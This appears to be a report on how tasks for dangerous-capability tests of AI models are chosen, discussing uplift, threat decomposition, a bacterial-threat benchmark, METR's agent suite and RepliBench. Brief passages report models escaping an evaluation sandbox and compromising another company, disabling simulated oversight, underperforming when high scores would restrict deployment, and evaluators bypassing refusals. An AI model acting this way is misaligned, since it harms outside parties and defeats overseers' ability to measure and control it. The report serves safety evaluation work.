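# Choosing dangerous-capability test tasks for AI models without a simulator or expert consensus

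## What dangerous-capability tests measure, and what is missing to check them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could lead to severe harm. The models are general-purpose, mostly large language models like those behind chatbots. The harms are mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous action by a model that people can no longer stop. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, government institutes also run them, and the results inform decisions about safeguards and release. The tests almost always use tasks chosen to stand in for the dangerous act, and for most of these harms nobody can check the choice of tasks against real-world outcomes.

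Dangerous-capability testing is only a few years old. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the general case for it and listed nine capabilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy and sustain itself outside its developer's control). ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google's technical report *Gemini* (December 2023) included a section on dangerous capabilities, which reported that the strongest models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning.

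In November 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy called for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scores) for AI agents, and the British and American AI safety institutes later used several of the resulting benchmarks in pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards against weapons-related misuse because their tests could no longer rule out that the models were dangerous, although neither company had definitive evidence that they were. How well the test tasks represent the harm matters far more once models can pass the entry-level ones.

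### From a harm to a claim

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the decision that a test has to inform. In its cybersecurity example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system into use. She fears that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Before anyone writes a task, she settles who will read the results and what the test must cover. Specialists will read the results and advise her, and the test only has to cover the coming year and her own jurisdiction. It needs no scenario about nuclear plants if her jurisdiction has none.

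The next link is a threat model, a description of who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. The official narrows hers to insiders, developers who work for an infrastructure operator and turn against it. An insider can already program and knows the site, so a model adds little by helping him write code or scout the target. He lacks the skill to move from the machine he is authorized to use to restricted ones without setting off alarms. A step like this is a bottleneck, meaning that a path to harm requires it and actors mostly fail at it without help. Gekker and colleagues would concentrate testing on bottlenecks, the hardest parts of the work, and abilities that let an attack scale.

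The official then sets a threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. Code that basic security software would catch does little damage in a monitored network, so the official can set the threshold at an attack that would probably escape standard security products. Gekker and colleagues want specialists to agree on the threshold at the design stage. Once the scores are in, a dispute about the threshold is really a dispute about whether to judge the model dangerous.

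No utility will lend out its control network for a test, so the evaluator builds a practice network and lets the model act freely on it. This is a proxy task, a safe and feasible task meant to represent the dangerous one. Suppose the model reaches the protected machine in 3 of 20 attempts. That is its score, but the official asked for a claim about risk. This may be a rule-out claim (the model lacks the dangerous capability) or a rule-in claim (the model has it).

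Developers mostly want tests that can rule out a dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this: it chooses tasks believed to represent the capabilities behind misuse, translates the danger threshold into a score, and argues that a model below that score cannot cause the harm. Open Philanthropy, in a later call that ran into 2025, also asked for tests on which a strong result would be compelling evidence that a model can do serious damage. Ruling out a capability and demonstrating one need different tasks, because failing an easy task is strong evidence of a model's limits but passing it is very weak evidence of danger.

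The official's question covers every operator in her jurisdiction, every kind of insider and every route through a network. An evaluation's hazard space is the set of all combinations of harm, actor and path that it is meant to assess. Coverage is the share of that space that the tasks represent, and one practice network represents a single point in it.

Evaluators can shorten the chain, but each way of doing so has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's overview of practice, describes tests that compare a new model with an older one that developers already judged safe. These tests need few resources, but any error in the earlier judgement carries over. Bottleneck tests depend on experts having identified the right bottleneck. The most demanding design has people act out a large part of the path, some with the model and some without, so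 the result depends less on anyone's guess about which step matters.

That last design measures uplift, which is how much more a person or group achieves with the model than with the other tools they have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

If 6 of 20 stand-in insiders reach the protected machine with the model and 2 of 20 reach it with a search engine and manuals, U is 3. If nobody succeeds without the model, U goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a wholly new capability that warrants the closest scrutiny. A small study can produce this result by chance. If the true success rate without the model were 14 percent, a group of 20 would still have no successes about one time in twenty. U also doesn't show the starting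 level, since a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 and a rise from 10 to 50 percent both give a U of 5.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is its tendency to do it. Shevlane and colleagues test them separately because a model can have either without the other. An obedient model is dangerous when it helps a criminal, and a badly behaved model may be too weak to hurt anyone. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes the same distinction.

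In the infrastructure example, the insider supplies the bad intent, and the model's propensities matter mainly through its willingness to go along. Many developers exclude even that willingness by testing a version of the model with its refusals turned down, on the assumption that a determined user would get past them anyway. Propensity matters much more when the feared actor is the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a cautious shortcut, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Evaluators then don't have to measure propensity, which is very hard to do, but their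 result describes a worst case.

Risk also depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks themselves. The danger to the utility depends on how many insiders have a grudge, how well the operator watches its network and how fast it can restore service, none of which a benchmark score measures. A model with a middling score could therefore do more harm in a place with a thousand badly defended operators than a high-scoring model could in a place with three well-defended ones.

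The word "elicitation" causes confusion because it refers to two different things. Capability elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or extra training. Too little of it produces a falsely reassuring score. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it markedly better. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting specialists' judgements, along with how uncertain they are. The official might use it to ask network engineers how often an insider with a given tool would get through. It would not replace missing data, though. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no evaluations or real incidents to calibrate on.

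### What a validated simulator would provide

Dangerous-capability tests lack two things that car safety tests have: ground truth and a validated simulator. In a car safety test, a laboratory drives a car into a barrier at a fixed speed and measures the forces on a dummy. Police, hospitals and insurers keep records of real crashes, so engineers can check whether fewer people are injured in the car models that did well in the laboratory, and change the test if not. Those records are ground truth, meaning known real outcomes against which a test can be checked. A validated simulator is an artificial environment whose results are proven to match real outcomes.

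According to *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), evaluation improved safety in other fields because it tracked real-world risks, and monitoring after release sometimes led to corrections in pre-release tests. In one case, an American database of medical-device incidents revealed failures that differed by race, which informed new guidelines on whom early device trials should represent.

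The infrastructure official has neither ground truth nor a validated simulator. In her case, ground truth would be a record of real insider attacks, with and without the model's help, and how each ended. A validated simulator would be a practice network for which past results show how often tools that work there also work in real plants.

Rarity alone does not explain the gap, because engineers have estimated the probability of reactor meltdowns, which are also rare. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues use as a template, split a catastrophic failure into smaller observable events, gave each a probability and combined them in a logical tree. Engineers could do this because they could list the ways a reactor fails. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment, where failure depends partly on the choices of an attacker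 who adapts.

AI behaviour can be predicted in some settings. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) presents a way to forecast a new model's everyday behaviour before release. The developer takes the openings of past conversations, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply and inspects the results. After release, the developer can compare the forecast with real use. The method depends on a large stock of ordinary conversations, and there is no comparable stock of attacks on power stations.

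### Why the ground truth is missing

The most obvious reason is that researchers are not allowed to attempt the real task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish the results, risk unintentionally breaking national security laws or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. They use similar but harmless procedures instead. More realistic tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real settings, and that they should not do so, given such containment failures.

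Severe harms are also rare or without precedent. Shevlane and colleagues have in mind events on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No one can estimate a rate from a handful of such events, let alone from none. Small test sets have a similar problem. If a model produced a harmful answer once in 100,000 prompts, a set of 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers more than 99 times in 100. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) estimates that public benchmarks fall short by three orders of magnitude for rare harms, and beyond a certain rarity no benchmark of feasible size gives enough evidence.

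Some of the steps towards causing harm are physical. A model can explain a procedure, but it cannot supply controlled materials, a working facility or practical skill, and a computer test does not cover the steps that need them. Trials with human participants cover more, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they remove some of an attacker's obstacles, since the organisers provide the laboratory, the materials and a well-defined goal. A trial can therefore overstate the danger, while its harmless stand-in task understates how hard the danger is to measure.

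Finally, those who hold the relevant data often don't share it. Governments classify much of it, especially data on the use of AI by states, and attackers do not publish their methods. Public incident records tend to omit which tools were involved, and vulnerability databases typically leave out AI's contribution even where other sources confirm it. Jackson and colleagues add that as AI spreads into ordinary work, attacks carried out without it become harder to find, and any estimate of uplift needs those attacks as a baseline.

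### How the gap differs between domains

Cyber evaluators are the best placed to check their tests against real events. The real environment is software, so they can build practice networks, or cyber ranges, that resemble it fairly closely, and real attacks occur in large numbers. The comparison is still loose, since a rise in reported attacks may come from AI or from better detection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between test results and real harm as an unsolved problem, partly because real tasks have fuzzy goals and outcomes that are hard to measure.

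Biology has partial checks. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. This kind of evidence covers written protocols and laboratory work, but stops well short of building a weapon. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. Nuclear weapons have the highest physical and institutional barriers, so a test of a model's knowledge covers little of the path to one.

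There is almost nothing to check loss-of-control tests against. Experts disagree about which capabilities loss of control would require and whether it is plausible at all. Most of the evidence comes from staged experiments, in some of which models disabled simulated oversight, and from the July 2026 incident, in which capable models acted outside their bounds on real systems. That incident shows that this can happen, but not how often. Unlike cars in crash tests, leading models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. Results from a simulator may therefore not carry over to real use, because a model that recognizes the simulator may behave differently in it.

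Engineers' standard way to compensate for an imperfect simulation is to add a margin, called a safety factor, to its result. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends small factors for well-validated simulations of constrained environments and larger ones for complex real-world settings. This is sensible advice for a cyber range, but for loss of control, the size of the factor would be as much of a guess as the result it is supposed to correct.

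Evaluators in all these domains therefore choose their tasks from the literature, threat models and expert judgement. The infrastructure official, with her 3 successes out of 20, has to ask which parts of the hazard space the practice network leaves out, how much weight to give her specialists' agreement on the task, if they agree, and which claim about risk the score supports. The last question is about validity, the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a test result. Her score may be enough to reject a rule-out claim but fall far short of supporting a rule-in claim.

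## How a path to harm becomes a list of tasks

An evaluator who cannot test a dangerous act as a whole can split it into steps and test those. This method, called decomposition, turns a threat model into a list of tasks small enough to run safely and score. Much of the judgement in a dangerous-capability evaluation goes into listing the steps, because any step left off the list is not tested.

### From an actor to a test task

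The evaluator first chooses an actor and a harm. The infrastructure official chose an insider and an attack on a control network. A foreign intelligence service planning the same attack would need a different list, because it already has most of the skills an insider lacks. The model's strengths can also guide the choice. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study from the time of GPT-4, looked first at whether a model gives people better access to information about known threats, because language models were best at synthesizing existing text. That reasoning suits models that operate software on their own less well than it suited models that mostly answered questions.

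Next, the evaluator lists the steps the actor must complete. The insider has to learn how the site works, write a program, get it onto a restricted machine unnoticed, and disrupt something that staff cannot quickly restore. These lists vary in detail. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to release. OpenAI tests models on each stage with long-form questions it wrote with the specialist firm Gryphon Scientific. Other evaluators have listed more than a hundred tasks for bacteria alone. Specialists can agree on five stages fairly quickly, but a model that can do only the easy half of a stage may look competent at all of it. A long list shows more precisely where a model helps, but the evaluator has to make many more decisions about what belongs on it.

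The evaluator then marks which steps are essential. The insider must reach the restricted machine, but he doesn't have to hide his tracks afterwards for the attack to work, though doing so helps him escape. Scoring has to reflect this distinction, because a model that can do four of a path's five essential steps averages 80 percent even though the path is still blocked. Giving more weight to important items only partly solves the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used such weights in a trial with 20 participants, which graded novices' plans on 14 pass-or-fail indicators. Under such a scheme a plan can, in principle, earn a high total and still fail on an essential step. A step may also be essential on one route and irrelevant on another, so the list has to branch, much like the logical trees that reactor engineers used.

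The evaluator then looks for bottlenecks, the steps at which actors mostly fail without help. The best evidence is records of failed attempts. If there are none, the evaluator has to ask specialists.

Finally, the evaluator writes a safe task for each remaining step. She can replace the target with a harmless counterpart, ask for a plan instead of having the model carry out the step, or test a general skill the step depends on. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does this. Each test measures a single capability, such as using biological software, and a suite of tests covers one route of attack. ABC-Bench, for instance, consists of separate biological tasks for AI agents. If a different route becomes more worrying, SecureBio can recombine its existing tests. However, no single test in such a suite measures the ability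 to carry a plan from one step to the next, which an attacker also needs.

Evaluators can also start with laws and official guidance instead of an attacker. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) derives eight categories of biological risk from the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, US executive orders and the EU's AI Act. Two computational biologists then led the design of the test scenarios. A reader can trace every category to a public document, which makes the choice of categories easy to defend to a regulator. But laws list what governments want to prevent and contain little about where attackers get stuck.

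### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework

The most detailed public example of decomposition is a series of three papers from December 2025 by a team from the companies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group. It covers only bacterial weapons, as a pilot for other threats. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) say they wanted to improve on earlier benchmarks, which used unconnected questions, treated all attackers as equally capable and left out the parts of an attack that are not biology. Those benchmarks also tested whether answers were right, but did not test whether a search engine would have done as well.

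| Level | What it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Category | A broad part of the path | 9 |
| Element | A component of a category | 27 |
| Task | Something an attacker must do, or would benefit from doing | 117 |
| Query | A question an attacker might ask in order to do it | 2,991 written, 1,361 kept |
| Prompt | A full request to put to a model | Over 7,000 gathered, 1,010 kept |

The team drafted the categories and elements from the literature and its own earlier work. Ten specialists then checked the draft for anything missing or misconceived. Their current and past employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the White House science office and university departments of medicine and microbiology. Their comments changed both the contents and the structure of the draft. The team had started with a chain of events, but the specialists made clear that an attacker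 can take alternative routes and return to earlier stages, so the team called the result a schema.

The same ten people listed the tasks, each starting with the elements they knew best. Ackerman and colleagues required each task to be specific to biological weapons and to be a core requirement that would stay much the same for at least five years. The specialists labelled each task as essential or as "preferred but not necessary", and noted whether it applied always or only to certain agents, aims or routes, and whether it was technical, operational or both. They also guessed how much AI could help with it, on a scale from "none" to "extensive". After the team merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained.

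Seven specialists and eight non-specialists then wrote the questions that an attacker might ask. Each task had at least three writers, including at least one specialist, and five if the ten experts expected AI to help extensively with it. This was a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it meant that an early guess about what AI can do, which the authors call "hardly a definitive judgment", determined which tasks got the most questions. If the guess was wrong, the benchmark has too few questions on the tasks where AI helps most.

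Queries still have to be turned into test prompts. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources for these prompts: writers working through a web-based process, red teaming (in which participants play attackers) and existing benchmarks. According to the plan in the first paper, the writers had an incentive to produce prompts that would distinguish a model from a search engine, and role-players of differing skill worked through immersive scenarios. The role-play was meant to bring up requests that cut across several tasks, which people tend to miss when they work through a list one task at a time.

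Many benchmarks substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one, but this one includes pathogens that governments control. The team argues that there is less public information about laboratory work with a controlled pathogen than with a harmless one, but sometimes more about its history as a weapon. A model's score on the harmless substitute could therefore be too high or too low. To limit the danger of publishing prompts about controlled pathogens, the team supplies no answers with them. Developers therefore cannot train a model on the answers, but experts must grade the responses in every run because an automatic check cannot.

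### What each filter may wrongly remove

Fewer than half of the 2,991 queries and about one in seven of the candidate prompts survived filtering. Each filter had a sensible purpose but could also discard something the benchmark needed.

Researchers first removed queries that were easy to answer without AI, since these cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. But a question is easy to look up only for someone who knows the right words and can recognize a good source. A trained researcher who finds the answer in a minute may remove a question that would have taken a novice a week. In the same review, the researchers also removed queries that nobody could understand. Some of these were surely useless, but unskilled people ask confused questions, and language models are often good at working out what they mean. This rule may therefore remove the cases in which a model helps most.

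A second group of researchers merged queries that had the same substance, which prevents one topic from counting many times. Merging also discards information. A question that five people wrote independently is probably one that an attacker would ask, but after merging it counts the same as a question only one person wrote. Different wordings would also have shown whether a model answers a question reliably or only for certain phrasings.

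The team then set aside queries about terrorism in general, such as those on covert communication, for possible use in other security benchmarks, where they would apply to several kinds of attack. It had restricted the tasks for the same reason, and also because overlapping items produce correlated scores. A biological attack still requires these general steps, though, so a developer who runs only this benchmark could see a reassuring score for a model that would help greatly with them.

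Some queries were so specific that they already resembled prompts, and the team moved those to the next stage, where little should have been lost.

The prompts went through removal of duplicates, a check against web search and general quality control. The check against web search matters most, because it is what connects the benchmark to uplift. The team tried to answer each prompt with traditional search tools and kept those that it could not easily answer. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, give four reasons for which a prompt could pass:

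- The information was possibly not on the web.
- The question required analysis beyond simple searches.
- The information was probably available, but finding all of it would have taken a long time, possibly several hours.
- The search gave an inaccurate answer.

Anthropic has argued for such a comparison in general, saying that a model's usefulness should be judged against the most accessible alternative, which is the internet. But Anthropic made the comparison with people, who had up to two days to draft a plan, some with a model and some with only basic internet resources. A filter takes much less work, but it checks one prompt at a time. It removes twenty questions that are each easy to look up, even though the answers may be very hard to combine into a plan and language models are good at combining them.

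The check can also go out of date, because if someone posts an answer online, the prompt no longer separates a model from a search engine. Attackers today have other AI models as well as search engines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its model with Kimi K3, another AI model, to assess how much risk a new release adds to what is already available. If web search can't answer a prompt but Kimi K3 answers it well, the prompt would pass the filter, even though a new model that also answers it adds almost no risk. Whether that prompt belongs in the set depends on whether the developer wants to know the total danger from AI or only the part due to its own release.

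Another gap follows from the authors' own argument for using real pathogens. They checked each prompt against web search with one particular bacterium filled in, but for part of the pilot they substituted others at random. The available information differs between bacteria, so a prompt that was hard to look up for one may be easy for another. Nobody appears to have repeated the check for the substituted bacteria.

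### What the pilot found

The team ran the prompts through one openly available model. It chose an open model because this was cheap and because any attacker could obtain one. It withholds the model's name because the model refused so little that publicity might help attackers. To get enough answers to study, the team used methods for getting around refusals, but the model still refused 8.1 percent of the prompts. After removing refusals and nonsensical replies, the team had 942 answers.

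Fifteen experts rated the answers, and each read roughly 200 to 400 of them. Some had doctoral-level training in microbiology or a related field, and others knew biodefence or the covert operations of terrorists and states. They scored each answer's accuracy, completeness and hazard to the public from 0 to 10, and also rated how novel it was and how likely a user would be to accept it. The researchers took the median rating for each answer and discarded ratings far from it, which changed the medians by less than 2 percent.

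The model was usually right and seldom thorough. Its answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard. Ackerman and colleagues set a cautious threshold of 6 and a more tolerant one of 8. On all three scales together, 10.0 percent of the answers reached the cautious threshold and 1.0 percent reached the tolerant one. The team also calculated a combined score, which has this form:

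$$R = (1-p)(1+n)\left(5H + \frac{A \times C}{2}\right)$$

Here H is hazard, A is accuracy and C is completeness. The penalty p rises when users would probably reject the answer, n is a bonus for novelty, and a further factor lowers the score of a model that refuses often. The multiplication sign printed between the two terms in the bracket must be a mistake, since multiplying them would give values of up to 2,500, while the thresholds for the combined score are 55 and 70. With addition, the average ratings give about 35 before the adjustments, close to the reported average of 33. The lower threshold was reached by 10.1 percent of the answers and the higher one by 1.6 percent.

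The paper concludes that the model poses a relatively low biosecurity risk and grades it B+ by the cautious standard and A− by the tolerant one. These grades are less trustworthy than the percentages. One of their three components is a looser test, which counts an answer if it is either hazardous or both accurate and complete. Overall, 47.6 percent of answers passed this test at the cautious threshold, but the paper's figures for the nine categories range from 75.9 to 94.4 percent, and an overall share cannot be lower than every share that makes it up. The category figures are close to those for accuracy alone, so the calculation probably left out completeness. The letter grades also seem to come from the wrong column of the paper's conversion table, because 47.6 percent at the cautious threshold earns an F in the printed table but a C on the report card. The paper also counts 124 answers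 above the lower threshold of the combined score, which is 10.1 percent of about 1,230 answers, not of 942.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the pilot would not have measured uplift, because no group of people attempted the tasks without the model. The authors infer uplift when web search could not easily answer a prompt and experts rated the model's answer highly. That inference is plausible for a single question, but it doesn't show that a person would get further along the path to harm. The 10 percent is also a share of the prompts that had already passed a filter for being hard to look up, not the share of an attack that the model makes possible. The paper breaks down its results by category and by the reason each prompt passed the filter, but not by whether the underlying task was essential, so a reader can't tell whether the worrying answers concern steps an attacker could skip.

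The pilot is still useful to a developer, though more modestly. The worrying answers were spread fairly evenly over the categories, so the authors recommended general safeguards over a fix for one topic. The developer can use the 124 prompts for retraining and repeat the test on each new version to look for changes. Expert grading takes longer than marking multiple-choice questions, but the authors say it costs far less than red teaming.

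### Four assumptions behind the task list

As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, none of their contributors has planned or carried out a biological attack, and the contributors worked from past cases and deduction. Ackerman and colleagues reply that these specialists have assessed real threats for governments or studied past programmes in depth, and so probably have a broader view than most attackers. That is a good answer for known methods. They acknowledge that it is weaker for new ones, because an attacker may have stronger motives to find an unusual route, and evaluators need to be at least as good as attackers at spotting harmful uses. Past cases are also a skewed sample, because scholars can mostly study only the ones that came to light. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are not enough alone and that developers should combine them with red teaming.

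The eight non-specialists stand in for attackers without technical training. The authors could hardly recruit real attackers, and they wanted questions that a specialist would never think of asking. But the non-specialists were "competent graduate students" or people of similar ability, and the sample backgrounds in the paper include doctoral research on terrorism and a master's course on nonproliferation. These people know how to research a topic and how terrorists work. More importantly, each received a task that specialists had already defined, often with hints drawn from the specialists' notes on its sub-tasks. An unskilled attacker's greatest difficulty may be not knowing which task comes next or that it exists, and someone writing queries from a finished task list cannot reproduce that difficulty. The queries probably represent a novice with a good adviser better than they represent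 a novice alone.

Tasks must stay stable for five years because building the list is slow and a benchmark that expires each year is of little use for comparing models. The structure also makes updates easier, because a change in one route means revising only the tasks on that route. The basic requirements of an attack will probably change slowly, but which of them are difficult can change much faster, and so can the experts' ratings of where AI helps. The rule may also have excluded what matters most about new technology, since specialists who must name only stable requirements will tend to leave out routes that have just become possible. The benchmark does not cover language models combined with automated laboratories or with AI tools for biological design, as its authors acknowledge. *DRYLAB-Bench* includes tasks in which a model uses such design tools because its makers found earlier benchmarks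 lacking in that area.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) credits the Framework with more realistic threat scenarios but calls it "primarily task-centric", because it has no explicit scale for how far a model's help escalates. In the paper's own experiment, the same language model correctly answered 74.6 percent of a standard set of questions on biological and chemical hazards when used alone, and 78.5 percent when it worked as an agent with tools. The gain is small and comes from a multiple-choice test, so it shows little about real attacks, but it suggests that testing a model alone may slightly underestimate the systems people build on it.

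The last assumption is that readers can trust a list they cannot see. The team restricts the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack, and the public version omits the details of four of the nine categories. People with a record of work in AI safety can request the full schema. The reason for the restriction is convincing, but the team also presents it as a strength that the structure is explicit enough for other researchers to criticise, and most of those researchers have only the outline. They can check the method and the counts, but not whether an essential task is missing. Outside readers can catch errors in what is published, such as the conflicting percentages in the pilot's tables. Only the small number of people with access could catch a comparable mistake in the task list, and many of them helped write it.

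### Starting from abilities

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by testing general abilities first and connecting them to a harm later. METR, formerly ARC Evals, did this in an early public suite of tasks for AI agents. The suite measures something like the ability to do professional engineering and research unaided. Most of the tasks are new, to reduce the chance that a model has memorized the solution. METR estimated how long each task takes a person with the relevant expertise, using data from real attempts where it had them, and the hardest take a week. METR acknowledged that the suite had few tasks, especially difficult ones, and that they were "not that closely tied to particular threat models".

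An example protocol that METR published with the suite turns the results into one number. It sorts the tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the level below. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get L, which converts into a length of time in hours:

$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}$$

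Suppose a model succeeds at 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of the tasks on the five lowest levels and at none on the top two. L is then 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. The protocol uses average success rates instead of counting a task as solved if the model manages it once, because most of the tasks are routine work that an autonomous system would have to do repeatedly. A model that completes such a task one time in ten will almost never complete dozens of them in a row. Average success rates would be the wrong measure for a harm that requires only one success among many attempts. For those cases, METR suggested giving the model more resources and letting it decide how to use them.

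With this approach, one set of tasks covers many threats, and the human times can be measured instead of guessed. An evaluator can follow progress across several generations of models, and the task list reveals no route to an attack. But a score such as an H of 1.7 hours does not measure how much harm a model could do. Someone still has to work out at what score an autonomous system becomes dangerous, which takes the threat modelling that METR postponed by using the general suite. The protocol offered only a very cautious guideline, that a model with an H below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. It would also miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers.

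*RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lies between a general suite and a full account of an attack. UK AISI started with one danger, autonomous replication (another term for self-proliferation), and identified four things a system would have to be able to do. It would have to obtain resources, get hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install a copy on other computers, and keep it running there for a long time. UK AISI divided each of these abilities further until every branch ended in something it could test, which produced 86 tasks in 20 families. Earlier tests had covered only some of the abilities, such as copying weights from one machine to another.

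*RepliBench* reports that five leading models of the time could start up machines at cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract weights protected by simple security, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. It concludes that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of its components and were improving quickly. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute later measured fast increases in self-replication capabilities, which supports the conclusion about improvement more than the one about threat. In that later work, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups its autonomy tasks, which are still proxies, into early skills that dangerous capabilities build on, simplified AI research, and "simplified self-replication".

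Splitting an ability into components makes a negative result much more informative than a low overall score. An evaluator can identify the obstacle that stopped the model, check whether the next model gets past it, and warn the people who maintain it, in this case the companies that check their customers' identities. Because the whole path runs on computers, models can also carry out the steps in a test environment, whereas with the bacterial prompts they only produce text for experts to judge. RepliBench also doesn't need anyone to play the attacker, because the attacker in its threat model is the AI system being tested.

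Putting the components back together is harder, because component scores don't determine the result for the whole path, even when every component is the right one. A model that succeeded nine times in ten at each of 20 independent steps, with one attempt at each, would complete the whole sequence only about 12 percent of the time. It would do much better if it could notice a failure and try again. A failure on one component can also be misleading, because the model may have another route. For example, a model that can't pass an identity check might persuade a person to do it. RepliBench's reassuring conclusion about those five models depended partly on nobody having overlooked a way around the steps they failed.

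## How much of the hazard space a set of tasks covers

A model can fail every task in a test and still be able to do something dangerous that the test left out. The lower a test's coverage, meaning the share of the hazard space that its tasks represent, the more of these abilities it can miss. Coverage is hard to measure because a test can be incomplete in several ways at once and nobody has a full list of what it should contain.

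### The dimensions of coverage

The infrastructure official's practice network covers one kind of harm, disruption of a control system. An insider could also steal records or lock the operator out of its own computers, and a test of disruption shows little about theft.

Each harm also has many paths. Gekker and colleagues discuss a suite that tests whether a model can find security flaws in software. One suite can't contain every meaningfully different flaw, so they recommend varying the type of flaw, the attack setting and the programming language. Models don't improve evenly, and a suite built around one type of flaw would miss a sudden improvement in finding another. Even a different coding style or irrelevant information can noticeably change a model's success rate. With only one task per path, the score may depend more on how someone wrote the task than on what the model can do.

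Within a path, a test can cover some steps and neglect others. Ackerman and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks left out operational steps, such as avoiding detection. These steps interact with the technical ones, since different ways of producing a weapon require different precautions against discovery. The team's schema also includes the decision to attack, because someone with access to a capable model may feel more confident of success. A test that starts after that decision cannot detect this effect.

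A set of tasks also reflects the needs of a particular kind of actor. A state's weapons programme might want help with large-scale production, while a small group of extremists might need help to produce anything. Ackerman and colleagues give the small group special attention because low-skilled actors are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model.

Developers often describe the malicious actor vaguely or not at all. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. The start-up Magic describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor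 for weapons or cyberattacks.

These details affect how to read a score. If a model succeeds in 15 percent of attempts, like the official's 3 in 20, an insider who can try five times unnoticed has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who can try a hundred times will almost certainly succeed. A tester therefore has to know how much time and money the actor has before deciding how many attempts to allow. Zhang proposes describing actors by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. With only three levels for each, there would be 729 kinds of actor for every path.

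Tasks also differ in difficulty. If every task is far beyond a model's ability, a score of zero doesn't show how close the next model will be to the danger threshold. Gekker and colleagues usually prefer a range of difficulties, which can include tasks below the threshold that show progress towards it. But difficulty is hard to measure. One cyber benchmark measures it by how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle, but that time can be long merely because a computer had to try a huge number of combinations.

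### The denominator problem

Coverage is a share, so calculating it takes two numbers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{hazards that the tasks represent}}{\text{all hazards in the hazard space}}$$

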